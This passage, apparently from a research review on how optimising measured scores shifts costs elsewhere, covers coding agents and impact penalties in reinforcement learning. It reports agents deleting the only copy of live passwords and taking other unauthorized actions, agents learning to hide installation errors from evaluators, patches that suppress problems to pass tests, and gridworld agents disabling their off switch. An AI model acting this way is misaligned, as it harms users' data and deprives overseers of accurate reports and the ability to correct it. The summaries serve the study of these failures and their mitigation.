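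OpenAI points out that tests can also be too strict, since the tests in a pull request check one specific change and may reject other valid solutions. This seems to have mattered little here, as METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of the 27 issues they checked.

This is better evidence of neglect than of displacement. The tests miss faults that maintainers care about, but a comparison at one point in time can't show that agents passed more tests by writing worse code. Newer agents also did better with maintainers, though their gains there may have been smaller than on the tests. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after comments.

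### Who reviews the extra code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PRs per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
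| Median lines changed per PR | 35 | 61 |
| PRs with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| PRs with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| PRs with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of PRs at the company grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were active, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many PRs per reviewer. At first, about 11 of every 100 PRs had no human review. Afterward, there were 310 PRs for every 100 before, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review.

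The share of PRs that were reverts, which undo an earlier PR, fell slightly, whereas one would expect it to rise if lighter review had let through many more faulty changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written PR with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. However, they estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix PRs per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all PRs. They can't tell whether those fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

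The case shows that some reviewing work was displaced, but not that the software was damaged. Doubling the number of changes would take more reviewing whoever wrote them, and the target simply left that work out. But reviewers also spent longer on AI-written PRs, which took about 20% more time to get from first human review to merging than the same developers' other PRs, after adjusting for size. The company kept up largely by replacing human review with automated review and approvals without comment, and its target didn't record this change or the extra review time.

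AI may not have caused the whole increase in output. He and colleagues attribute a rise of roughly 1.5-fold to developers' own use of AI tools. The rest appeared in early 2026 among both users and nonusers, and could have had other causes.

An earlier study offers a clearer case of work moving from one group to another. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, examined Microsoft's open-source projects after GitHub released Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in 2021. They compared projects in programming languages that Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits (recorded sets of code changes). The core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits themselves.

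Overall output still rose, so part of the gain was real. But counting only contributions would have missed the extra work for the most experienced people. This is the response channel, since Copilot did not assign the reviews. New contributors sent in more code, and core developers had to review it. The Copilot of 2021 only suggested code as people typed, so the size of the effect may differ for agents.

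### More code than finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether extra code becomes software that people use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effects of adopting code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

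| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks where people still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a simple illustration, give code X and human effort H equal weight and start both at 1:

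output = (½ · X⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

These results show neither displacement nor neglect of a particular harm. The increase in lines of code greatly overstates the gain, but releases rose by 30%. The benefit to users is less certain. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not, and a larger share of them failed to attract even a small audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

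### Changes nobody asked for

Agents' patches are often much longer than the ones human developers write for the same task, which could mean agents make many unnecessary changes. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, tested this on 7,660 successful patches from 18 recent models. They undid each block of changes separately and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they classified the block as unneeded.

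On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers. Most of the extra edits were new tests and documentation, which a reviewer may welcome. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' patches. But the agents left more unneeded code than the developers under a second check, which also counted a block as needed if removing it changed the program's behavior in the same way as the developers' patch.

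Unneeded code can still be harmful. Of the blocks Goel and colleagues could examine further, 89% changed what the program did, for example by suppressing an error on some inputs. These changes are side effects, but by this test they are not displacement, because removing any one block leaves the agent's score the same.

A habit of writing extra code could still help an agent pass the tests. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code (a rank correlation of −0.59 between the share of tasks solved and the share of code that was needed). This is consistent with stronger optimization causing the excess, but a comparison of 17 models can't establish the cause. On SWE-bench Verified, the two shares were almost unrelated.

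Goel and colleagues' attempt to clean up the patches produced a clearer example of displacement. Their program deleted a block of code whenever the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. It removed two-thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it deleted were needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved the task. Most of the wrongly deleted code handled cases that neither set of tests covered.

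Agents also take actions that never appear in a patch. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 scenarios around ordinary requests and recorded what agents did in about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains junk files and the only copy of some passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted the passwords.

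The share of runs with an unauthorized action ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the product and the model inside it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues, had the lowest rates. When the researchers removed a statement of what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code's rate rose from zero to 17.1% on matched scenarios.

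*SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorized actions on 19.5% of ordinary tasks, but it adapts its scenarios to draw out this behavior, so the figure isn't an estimate of the rate in everyday use. Its highest rate, 57.2%, came from OpenHands with another model, GLM-5, so neither the product nor the model alone determines the risk.

Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios that an agent could complete without overstepping. The agent therefore did not need to delete the passwords to succeed, and a test of whether the junk was gone would not detect the loss. This is again a side effect and a case of neglect. It could become displacement if developers also scored agents on finishing without interrupting the user, because asking for permission would then lower the score.

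### What the next task inherits

Poor code may pass its tests but make later changes harder. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compares how agents do at a second change when the first was written by a human or by an agent. It concludes that agents' code is harder to maintain. In one example, the human and agent code both passed the first tests, but only the change built on the human code passed the second.

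In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code for the earlier changes and once from their own. They solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code, and 14 points fewer if all tests from earlier changes also had to pass.

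Two-thirds of the agents' own starting points already failed some of those earlier tests. When a starting point passed all of them and did not already solve the next task, agents did about as well as on developers' code (2.7 points better, with a 95% range from 0.5 worse to 6.1 better). This suggests that the main problem was unfinished work, not code that passed its tests but was hard to build on. A benchmark that starts every task from developers' code misses this problem because it measures over too short a time. Leaving earlier tests broken is neglect, since it doesn't help the agent pass the next one.

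The two studies' results may differ partly because the earlier tests in the second study are stricter, or because its changes are small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions. Neither study measures how hard the code is for people to understand.

Some individual patches do look like displacement. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes agents that passed a task's tests by broadly suppressing a problem instead of fixing it precisely, which damaged the structure of the code. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the practice is.

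### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

Developers also train language models on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators compare two of a model's attempts and pick the better one. An algorithm infers a reward from their choices, and developers train the model further to maximize it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the evaluators see only part of what the agent did.

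In the main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (a package that needs the drivers) normally, or try to install it with a command that keeps error messages out of the log. The evaluator sees only the log. Stopping is worth 1, a successful installation 11, and a visible failure −4. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r is the extra harm of not telling the user.

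If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped or may have hidden a failure. An evaluator who puts the probability of a hidden failure at q values such a log at

(1 − q) · 1 + q · (−4 − r) = 1 − q · (5 + r)

Hiding a failure looks better than showing it whenever this is above −4, which means that q is below 5/(5 + r).

Suppose, for illustration, that r is 5, q is 0.2 and the installation succeeds half the time. The silent log then looks worth −1.

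| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −1 |
| Installs CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 1 | 5 |

Training on this feedback favors hiding errors, even though showing them is actually best. The installation fails just as often either way, so the whole loss of 2.5 comes from the user not knowing about the errors. This is displacement through the direct channel, because the agent makes the log look better by withholding information from the user.

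Hiding errors also weakens the incentive to avoid them. Turning a failure into a success raises the evaluator's score by 15 if failures are visible, from −4 to 11, but by only 12 if the agent hides them. Suppressing a message is probably also easier to learn than fixing an installation.

Making the evaluator more suspicious does not fully solve the problem. If q is 0.6, the evaluator values a silent log at −5, and the agent learns to show errors. But suppose the installation succeeds only a fifth of the time. Stopping is then the best choice, with a true value of 1, while trying openly is worth −1 on average. The suspicious evaluator still values the silent log at −5, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to leave a clear record. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and the earlier case deceptive inflation.

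They prove that at least one of the two must occur if the policy that looks best is not truly best, the truly best policy doesn't look best, and each situation always produces the same observation. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its value to the evaluator. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates its runs, and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underrates them. Then

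J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger. The right side must therefore be larger too, which requires more overrating, less underrating, or both.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss will be. It also assumes that evaluators don't know the agent's policy. An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would not be misled. Lang and colleagues trained simple agents on simulated feedback, and the switch between hiding and showing errors came where the formula predicts. But the simulation used the same assumptions as the theory, so it tests the mathematics more than how people judge real agents.

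They also gave the learning algorithm information about what the evaluator believed and could see. The algorithm then found the truly best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the feedback contained too little information to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. In practice, developers would also have to find out what each evaluator believes.

In a later test, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, gave a second model the whole record of the agent's actions and trained this monitor to find deception. A third model checked the monitor's accusations and penalized the agent for those it confirmed. In experiments with small language models, this reduced deception more than the other methods they tried, even when the monitor was less capable than the agent. The penalty still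 depends on a complete record and on the third model recognizing valid accusations.

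## Penalizing an agent for its side effects

A developer could take away points from coding agents that delete passwords while tidying a folder, but would then need a separate rule for everything else an agent might damage. An impact penalty replaces those rules with a general charge for changing the world:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the current state of the world, b is the baseline to compare it with, d measures how far apart they are, and λ is the weight of the penalty. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) shows that most proposals fit this form. It explains that the form rests on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to do harm than good.

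If the assumption holds, a designer could guard against displacement without knowing which variables the score leaves out. But the designer still has to choose a baseline, a measure and a weight. There are three common baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning.
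- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

The choice of baseline matters when the environment changes on its own. After an hour, the hands of a clock have left their starting position, so an agent with the first baseline is penalized for the passage of time. The other two baselines add no penalty, because the clock would have moved anyway.

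### A low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had a very powerful AI in mind. If its only goal were to make paperclips, it might take over the planet's resources to do so. They propose giving it the objective

U = u − μR

where u is the goal, R is the penalty and μ is the weight. The goal has an upper limit and the penalty does not, so the AI can't justify an enormous impact with an enormous number of paperclips.

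The baseline is a world in which the AI never turned on. Armstrong and Levinstein make this possible by imagining that the start signal has a tiny chance of failing. The AI then compares its forecast for the world where the signal arrived (X) with its forecast for the world where the signal failed (¬X).

Any action moves some atoms, so a comparison in full detail would always find a difference. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by a long list of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one combination of values for the whole list, the penalty can be the largest gap between the two forecasts:

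R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

The penalty compares forecasts, so it ignores effects that the AI can't foresee. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter, who then happens to decide a close election. The effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it, so making the breakfast counts as low impact.

The variables on the list don't have to matter to anyone. With millions or billions of them, the hope is that the AI could not take over the world without changing some. The method therefore defends against sweeping changes. It would probably not protect a folder of passwords, because losing the folder would hardly change any forecast for Dhaka or Shanghai.

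The penalty may also prevent useful work, because people would notice a successful AI and act differently. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exceptions for effects that people want. In one example, two AIs help aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each computes one coordinate on the assumption that the other AI is off, so by its calculation the laser will miss and its own answer will change nothing. The paper reports no experiments.

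### Counting what the agent can still reach

Later proposals are precise enough to test, at least in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated rooms made of squares. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by the options it removes. They define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = the average of γᴺ under the best policy for getting there

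where N is the number of steps the agent needs and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is below 1, distant states count for less. If γ is exactly 1, reachability is just the chance of ever getting there.

Earlier methods penalized an agent for making the baseline state itself hard to reach. But once an agent has broken one vase, it can't get back to a state with no broken vases, so it pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability corrects this by averaging the losses over all |S| states:

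d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

One of the test worlds is a room where a box blocks the agent's way. The room below illustrates the calculation. A is the agent, B the box, G the goal and # a wall. The agent can push the box but not pull it.

```
######
# A###
# B  #
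##   #
### G#
######
```

The agent's quickest route to the goal is to push the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. The agent can also walk around to the left of the box and push it right. Krakovna and colleagues give a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and subtract 1 for each move.

| | Push down | Push right |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the goal | 5 | 7 |
| Task reward | 45 | 43 |
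| Arrangements of agent and box still reachable, out of 60 | 10 | 47 |
| Penalty for losing the starting state | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0.83 | 0.22 |

(The penalties assume that γ is 1 and that the agent pays once, when it pushes the box.)

Pushing the box down is displacement, because the agent saves two moves by ruining something the task reward doesn't count. Neither route lets the agent restore the original arrangement. After pushing the box right, it can push the box back, but it then stands on the wrong side. The older penalty is therefore 1 for both routes, so the agent still takes the shortcut. With relative reachability, the agent pushes the box right if the penalty's weight is above about 3.2. Above about 198, it would do better to stand still, assuming standing still carries no penalty.

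### Keeping other goals attainable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalizes any change in how well it could pursue them:

penalty = λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under the i-th auxiliary function after taking action a in state s. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step, so the penalty uses the stepwise inaction baseline. The denominator keeps the penalty on the same scale whatever units the auxiliary rewards use.

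In the room above, the box can end up on six different squares, counting the one where it starts. Suppose each of the six auxiliary functions gives a reward of 1 if the agent can get the box onto a different one of these squares, however long it takes. All six rewards are attainable at first. Pushing down leaves only the one for the lower corner, so the penalty before weighting is 5/6. Pushing right rules out only that one, so the penalty is 1/6. Relative reachability also ranks pushing down as worse.

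The result depends on having enough auxiliary functions. If the designer picked only one of the six at random, it would have a one-in-six chance of being the lower corner. The agent would then receive the full penalty for pushing right and none for pushing down.

Turner and colleagues generate the auxiliary functions by assigning a random number to every state. Five functions were enough in their version of the box room. They infer that most goals depend on the same things, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals tends to preserve what people care about too.

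They also penalize increases in ability, so that people remain able to correct the agent. An agent that is about to be switched off will soon be able to pursue hardly any goal, so it gains ability by disabling the switch. A measure that counted only losses of ability would not penalize this.

### Rewarding the agent for future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. Instead of a penalty, they add a reward for being able to complete an unknown next task:

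extra reward = β · D · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and it is the same for every possible goal state. In a world without chance events, Vᵢ(s) is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to complete task i from state s. β is the weight, and D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

This version gives the agent a reason to meddle. If a person is about to eat some food, every future task involving the food will become impossible, so the agent can gain by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far and needs n′ steps for the same task. They then use

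Vᵢ = γ^max(n, n′)

If the person would have eaten the food anyway, the second agent can never complete a task that needs it. The value is then zero whatever the first agent does, so the first agent gains nothing by taking the food.

In a world without chance events, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. In the box room, for instance, the agent can still do 47 of 60 possible future tasks if it pushes the box right, but only 10 if it pushes the box down.

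### Results in small gridworlds

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in the box room and two other gridworlds, with 20 training runs for each design. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, and the agent should reach a goal without disturbing the dish. In Vase, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks, and should then leave it off. The table shows the results for the version with γ below 1.

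| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish | Safe | Safe |
| Inaction | Safe | Puts the vase back on the belt | Safe |
| Stepwise inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 on Sushi and 0.98 on Vase, so only the box room tests whether a penalty prevents harm. Sushi and Vase test whether the penalty itself causes harm, and a penalty with a poorly chosen baseline did cause harm.

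Turner and colleagues compared designs in five gridworlds, each testing one behavior: keeping a crate out of a corner, not bumping into a person, leaving the agent's own off switch alone, not putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and letting a pallet reach a person.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
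| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Same, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Same, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses, so the table does not show that attainable utility is the better measure.

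The future-task experiments used harder rooms, including two where boxes stand between the agent and some coins. Collecting a coin removes it for good, so the agent can't finish without doing something irreversible. The table gives the average number of undesirable events per run.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase in the way | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
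| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory in a room with only three boxes. The neural network could handle that room but prevented only about two-thirds of the damage.

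All of these are early results from rooms that the researchers built around one or two known hazards. The agents in the 2018 paper had a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if they did nothing, and so did most of the designs that Turner and colleagues compared. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight that gave the best results on the true objective, but a designer who needs an impact penalty can't measure that objective. The 2020 paper more realistically uses the largest weight at which the agent still completes its task, or earns at least 90% of the full reward when a neural network does the estimating.

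### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a larger test based on the Game of Life, a grid where cells live or die at each step depending on how many live neighbors they have, so a small change can spread a long way. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its score, but many are fragile and stand in its way. In some levels, spawners keep producing yellow cells at random.

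To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley let the level run for 1,000 more steps after the agent finished and compared the average position of the cells with what it would have been without the agent. They trained agents with the simplest penalty, λ for every cell that differs from its starting state. They tested these agents on 100 new levels of each kind, playing each level 10 times. The table shows the results for removing red cells.

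| Level type | Weight λ | Share of task completed | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| No spawners | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| No spawners | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – |
| Spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In static levels, the agents did less damage as the penalty's weight rose but also completed less of the task. With spawners, a weight of 0.5 slightly reduced damage to the green patterns but raised disruption of the yellow ones about tenfold. (Yellow cells vary at random, so a disruption score near 0.1 means no real disruption.) The penalty itself caused this displacement, because it counted each new yellow cell as a departure from the starting state. The agents learned to keep the grid closer to that state by destroying the spawners, which would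 normally have changed it.

A penalty can also make an agent much worse at its task without making it safer. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty weight of 0.1 reduced its success rate from 64% to 6.7%, while green side effects stayed about the same.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. They couldn't assign a random reward to every state, because a level can have billions of states. Instead, the agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to raise this number, then 3.9 million learning the real task, with a penalty for changing its ability to raise the number.

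| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Building, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

These numbers are encouraging, particularly for the levels with spawners, where an agent with the simple starting-state penalty usually earned no reward, and nobody told the agent that green cells mattered. But Turner and colleagues trained on sets of only eight levels and tested the agents on those same levels. Side effects tended to increase when they used more levels.

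They also found that four or eight auxiliary functions worked worse than one, although more had worked better in the small gridworlds. They could not explain this. If preserving arbitrary goals protects what people value because all goals depend on the same things, extra goals should help, or at least not hurt. The network may have learned the additional goals badly, but until someone finds the cause, it is hard to predict where else the method will work.

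*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) instead uses SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that can be reused across tasks.

### What has happened since 2025

Little of the work since 2025 applies a general impact penalty to language-model agents. The closest example is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which adapts attainable utility preservation by replacing the auxiliary goals with overseers' scores and adjusting the penalty's weight as failures occur.

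More often, researchers measure side effects without penalizing them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent took an unauthorized action, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. This also happened in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so a score based on task success would have missed most of the damage. Ambiguous requests had the highest rate of unauthorized actions, at 38.8% of runs.

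Other methods restrict particular actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that block hard-to-reverse actions or give each use of a tool only the permissions it needs. In the paper's own experiments, small models were trained on examples of actions they must not take. None of the variants learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request was ambiguous. Like an impact penalty, these methods treat irreversible actions as suspect, but someone has to decide in advance what each tool can do.

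Work on simpler agents also continues. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents in skills that change one chosen variable and penalizes changes in all the others relative to the starting state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline but penalizes only negative effects.

### Setting the weight

Armstrong and Levinstein warn against finding the weight by trial and error. A designer could start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing and lower it gradually until the AI becomes useful. But the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no safe weight in between.

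The gridworld results are more hopeful. In the box room above, the highest workable weight is about 60 times the lowest. Turner and colleagues found that in their version too, one could apparently start with a high weight and reduce it until the agent did its job safely. The weight was harder to set in SafeLife, where attainable utility agents became more cautious when the researchers raised the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and stopped moving altogether when they raised it further.

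The task reward also has to stay strong enough to keep the agent working. *RLVP* (2026) combines rewards for finishing a task with penalties for missteps along the way. In one test it reports, agents trained on a penalty alone never completed the task.

### Undoing the task

The inaction baseline can give an agent a reason to undo its own work. In the Vase world, the vase on the belt would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step until the agent puts it back. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent incurs no further penalty.

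But undoing an effect is sometimes useful. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the forecast of doing nothing from then on includes the broken vase. Closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a house whose door was never opened, so the agent closes the door.

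Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer the inaction baseline and suggest using the task reward to protect the intended result. In the Vase world, the designer would reward the agent for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. This seems reasonable, since designers usually know what the task is for, even if they can't list what the agent might damage.

Lindner and colleagues see three problems with using a reward to stop the agent from undoing the task. A reward large enough to work may also be large enough to make the agent accept other side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no clear finished state. An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. The researchers conclude that offsetting, their term for this kind of undoing, remains an unsolved problem.

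### Interfering with other people

An agent that should leave the world unchanged may try to stop people from changing it. With the starting-state baseline, agents took the customer's sushi, blocked the pallet and destroyed the spawners. Both inaction baselines mostly solve this because they include whatever would have happened without the agent.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that under the future-task method, an agent with no other task can't gain by departing from the baseline policy, but only in a world without chance events. Suppose a person who walks into the room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere if this is about to happen, and otherwise should not break the vase itself. To do both, it would have to compare its actions with what this particular person was going to do, rather than with an average over all possible visits. Krakovna and colleagues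 don't see how to make that comparison outside a simulator.

People also respond to what the agent does, and the stepwise comparison counts the resulting harm only if the agent predicts it when it acts. Once people have responded, their new behavior is part of the next baseline. The penalty therefore covers the response channel of displacement only as well as the agent can predict human behavior.

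Doing nothing can also cause harm. If an agent stops acting while driving a car, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) point out that an agent judged against inaction would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley add that the agent might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive choice. The usual response is to replace inaction with a safe default, such as following the road, much as the merging experiments used a reference policy. Someone must then design a default for each kind of task, which Lindner and colleagues regard as an open problem for any task that needs continuous control.

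### Gaming the penalty

A simple stepwise comparison with doing nothing can miss delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the agent never receives a penalty for breaking it.

The agent can instead compare two forecasts, one in which it takes its latest action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. The off-switch test shows how much this matters. Suppose an auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step. Staying on forever is then worth 250, and being off is worth nothing. A one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1 for disabling the switch, because an agent that waited could still disable it on the next step. Attainable utility preservation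 failed the test with this one-step comparison and passed with forecasts.

Forecasts close this loophole but may not close others. Armstrong and Levinstein note that several AIs could each have a low impact and still have a large one together. They propose making each AI indifferent to the others, but admit that this patches only one problem. They write that such patching stops when nobody can think of another reason the idea is unsafe, even though it may still be unsafe.

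### How someone describes the world

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so the penalty depends on how finely the designer has divided up the world. Suppose a room contains a vase, which is either whole or broken, and a dial with 100 settings. Together they have 200 possible states. If the agent breaks the vase, it can no longer reach half of them, so the penalty is 0.5. If it jams the dial, it can reach only 2 of them, so the penalty is 0.99. But if the designer had described the dial as simply high or low, the penalty for jamming it would also be 0.5. These penalties would be the same even if the vase were priceless and the dial worthless.

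Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which the agent could learn from human feedback. This would help, but people would again have to judge which parts of the world matter.

Too much detail causes a different problem. In a chaotic environment, every action leads to a different future from doing nothing, if only by slightly changing the weather. An agent that predicts such changes in detail receives a large penalty for everything it does and may stop acting. Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse variables are meant to hide such trivial differences. Lindner and colleagues reply that chaotic effects can show up in coarse variables too, and that a capable agent may develop a more detailed description to make better predictions. In their view, the measure has to distinguish harmful changes from neutral ones, which requires some information about what people value.

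### Effects the agent does not represent

An impact penalty can cover variables missing from the task reward, but only if the agent represents them in some form. If the agent represents two different states of the world identically, any difference calculated from those representations is zero.

In the box room, suppose pushing the box to the right makes a scraping noise that wakes a neighbor. The 60 arrangements include only the positions of the agent and the box, so neither relative reachability nor the future-task method gives the agent any reason to avoid the noise. The penalty makes things worse for the neighbor, because without it the agent would have pushed the box down.

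Armstrong and Levinstein reply that the agent needn't represent everything people care about, as long as harmful actions also disturb something it does represent. Turner and colleagues make a similar argument about goals. Broken factory equipment gets in the way of making many different products, so even an arbitrary set of goals is likely to include some that the damage makes harder to achieve. The argument is strongest for damage that limits what the agent itself can do later, and weaker for harms that don't, such as a neighbor's lost sleep.

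In SafeLife, the agents protected green cells that nobody had told them to protect, but they could see those cells. Turner and colleagues note that they had not tested the method in settings where the agent can observe only part of the state. They add that an agent may affect distant parts of the world without changing its ability to pursue its auxiliary goals.

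## Which system structures predict displacement

Researchers propose impact penalties because designers can't list everything an agent might damage. In many of the cases so far, however, the layout of the system gave some indication of where a cost would go. Five features make displacement more likely or more harmful:

- The measured part has a ready substitute, such as a free road beside a tolled one.
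- Total demand hardly responds, so people who leave the measured part have to turn up somewhere else.
- The part that receives them is already near capacity.
- The score covers only some of the places, people or quantities involved.
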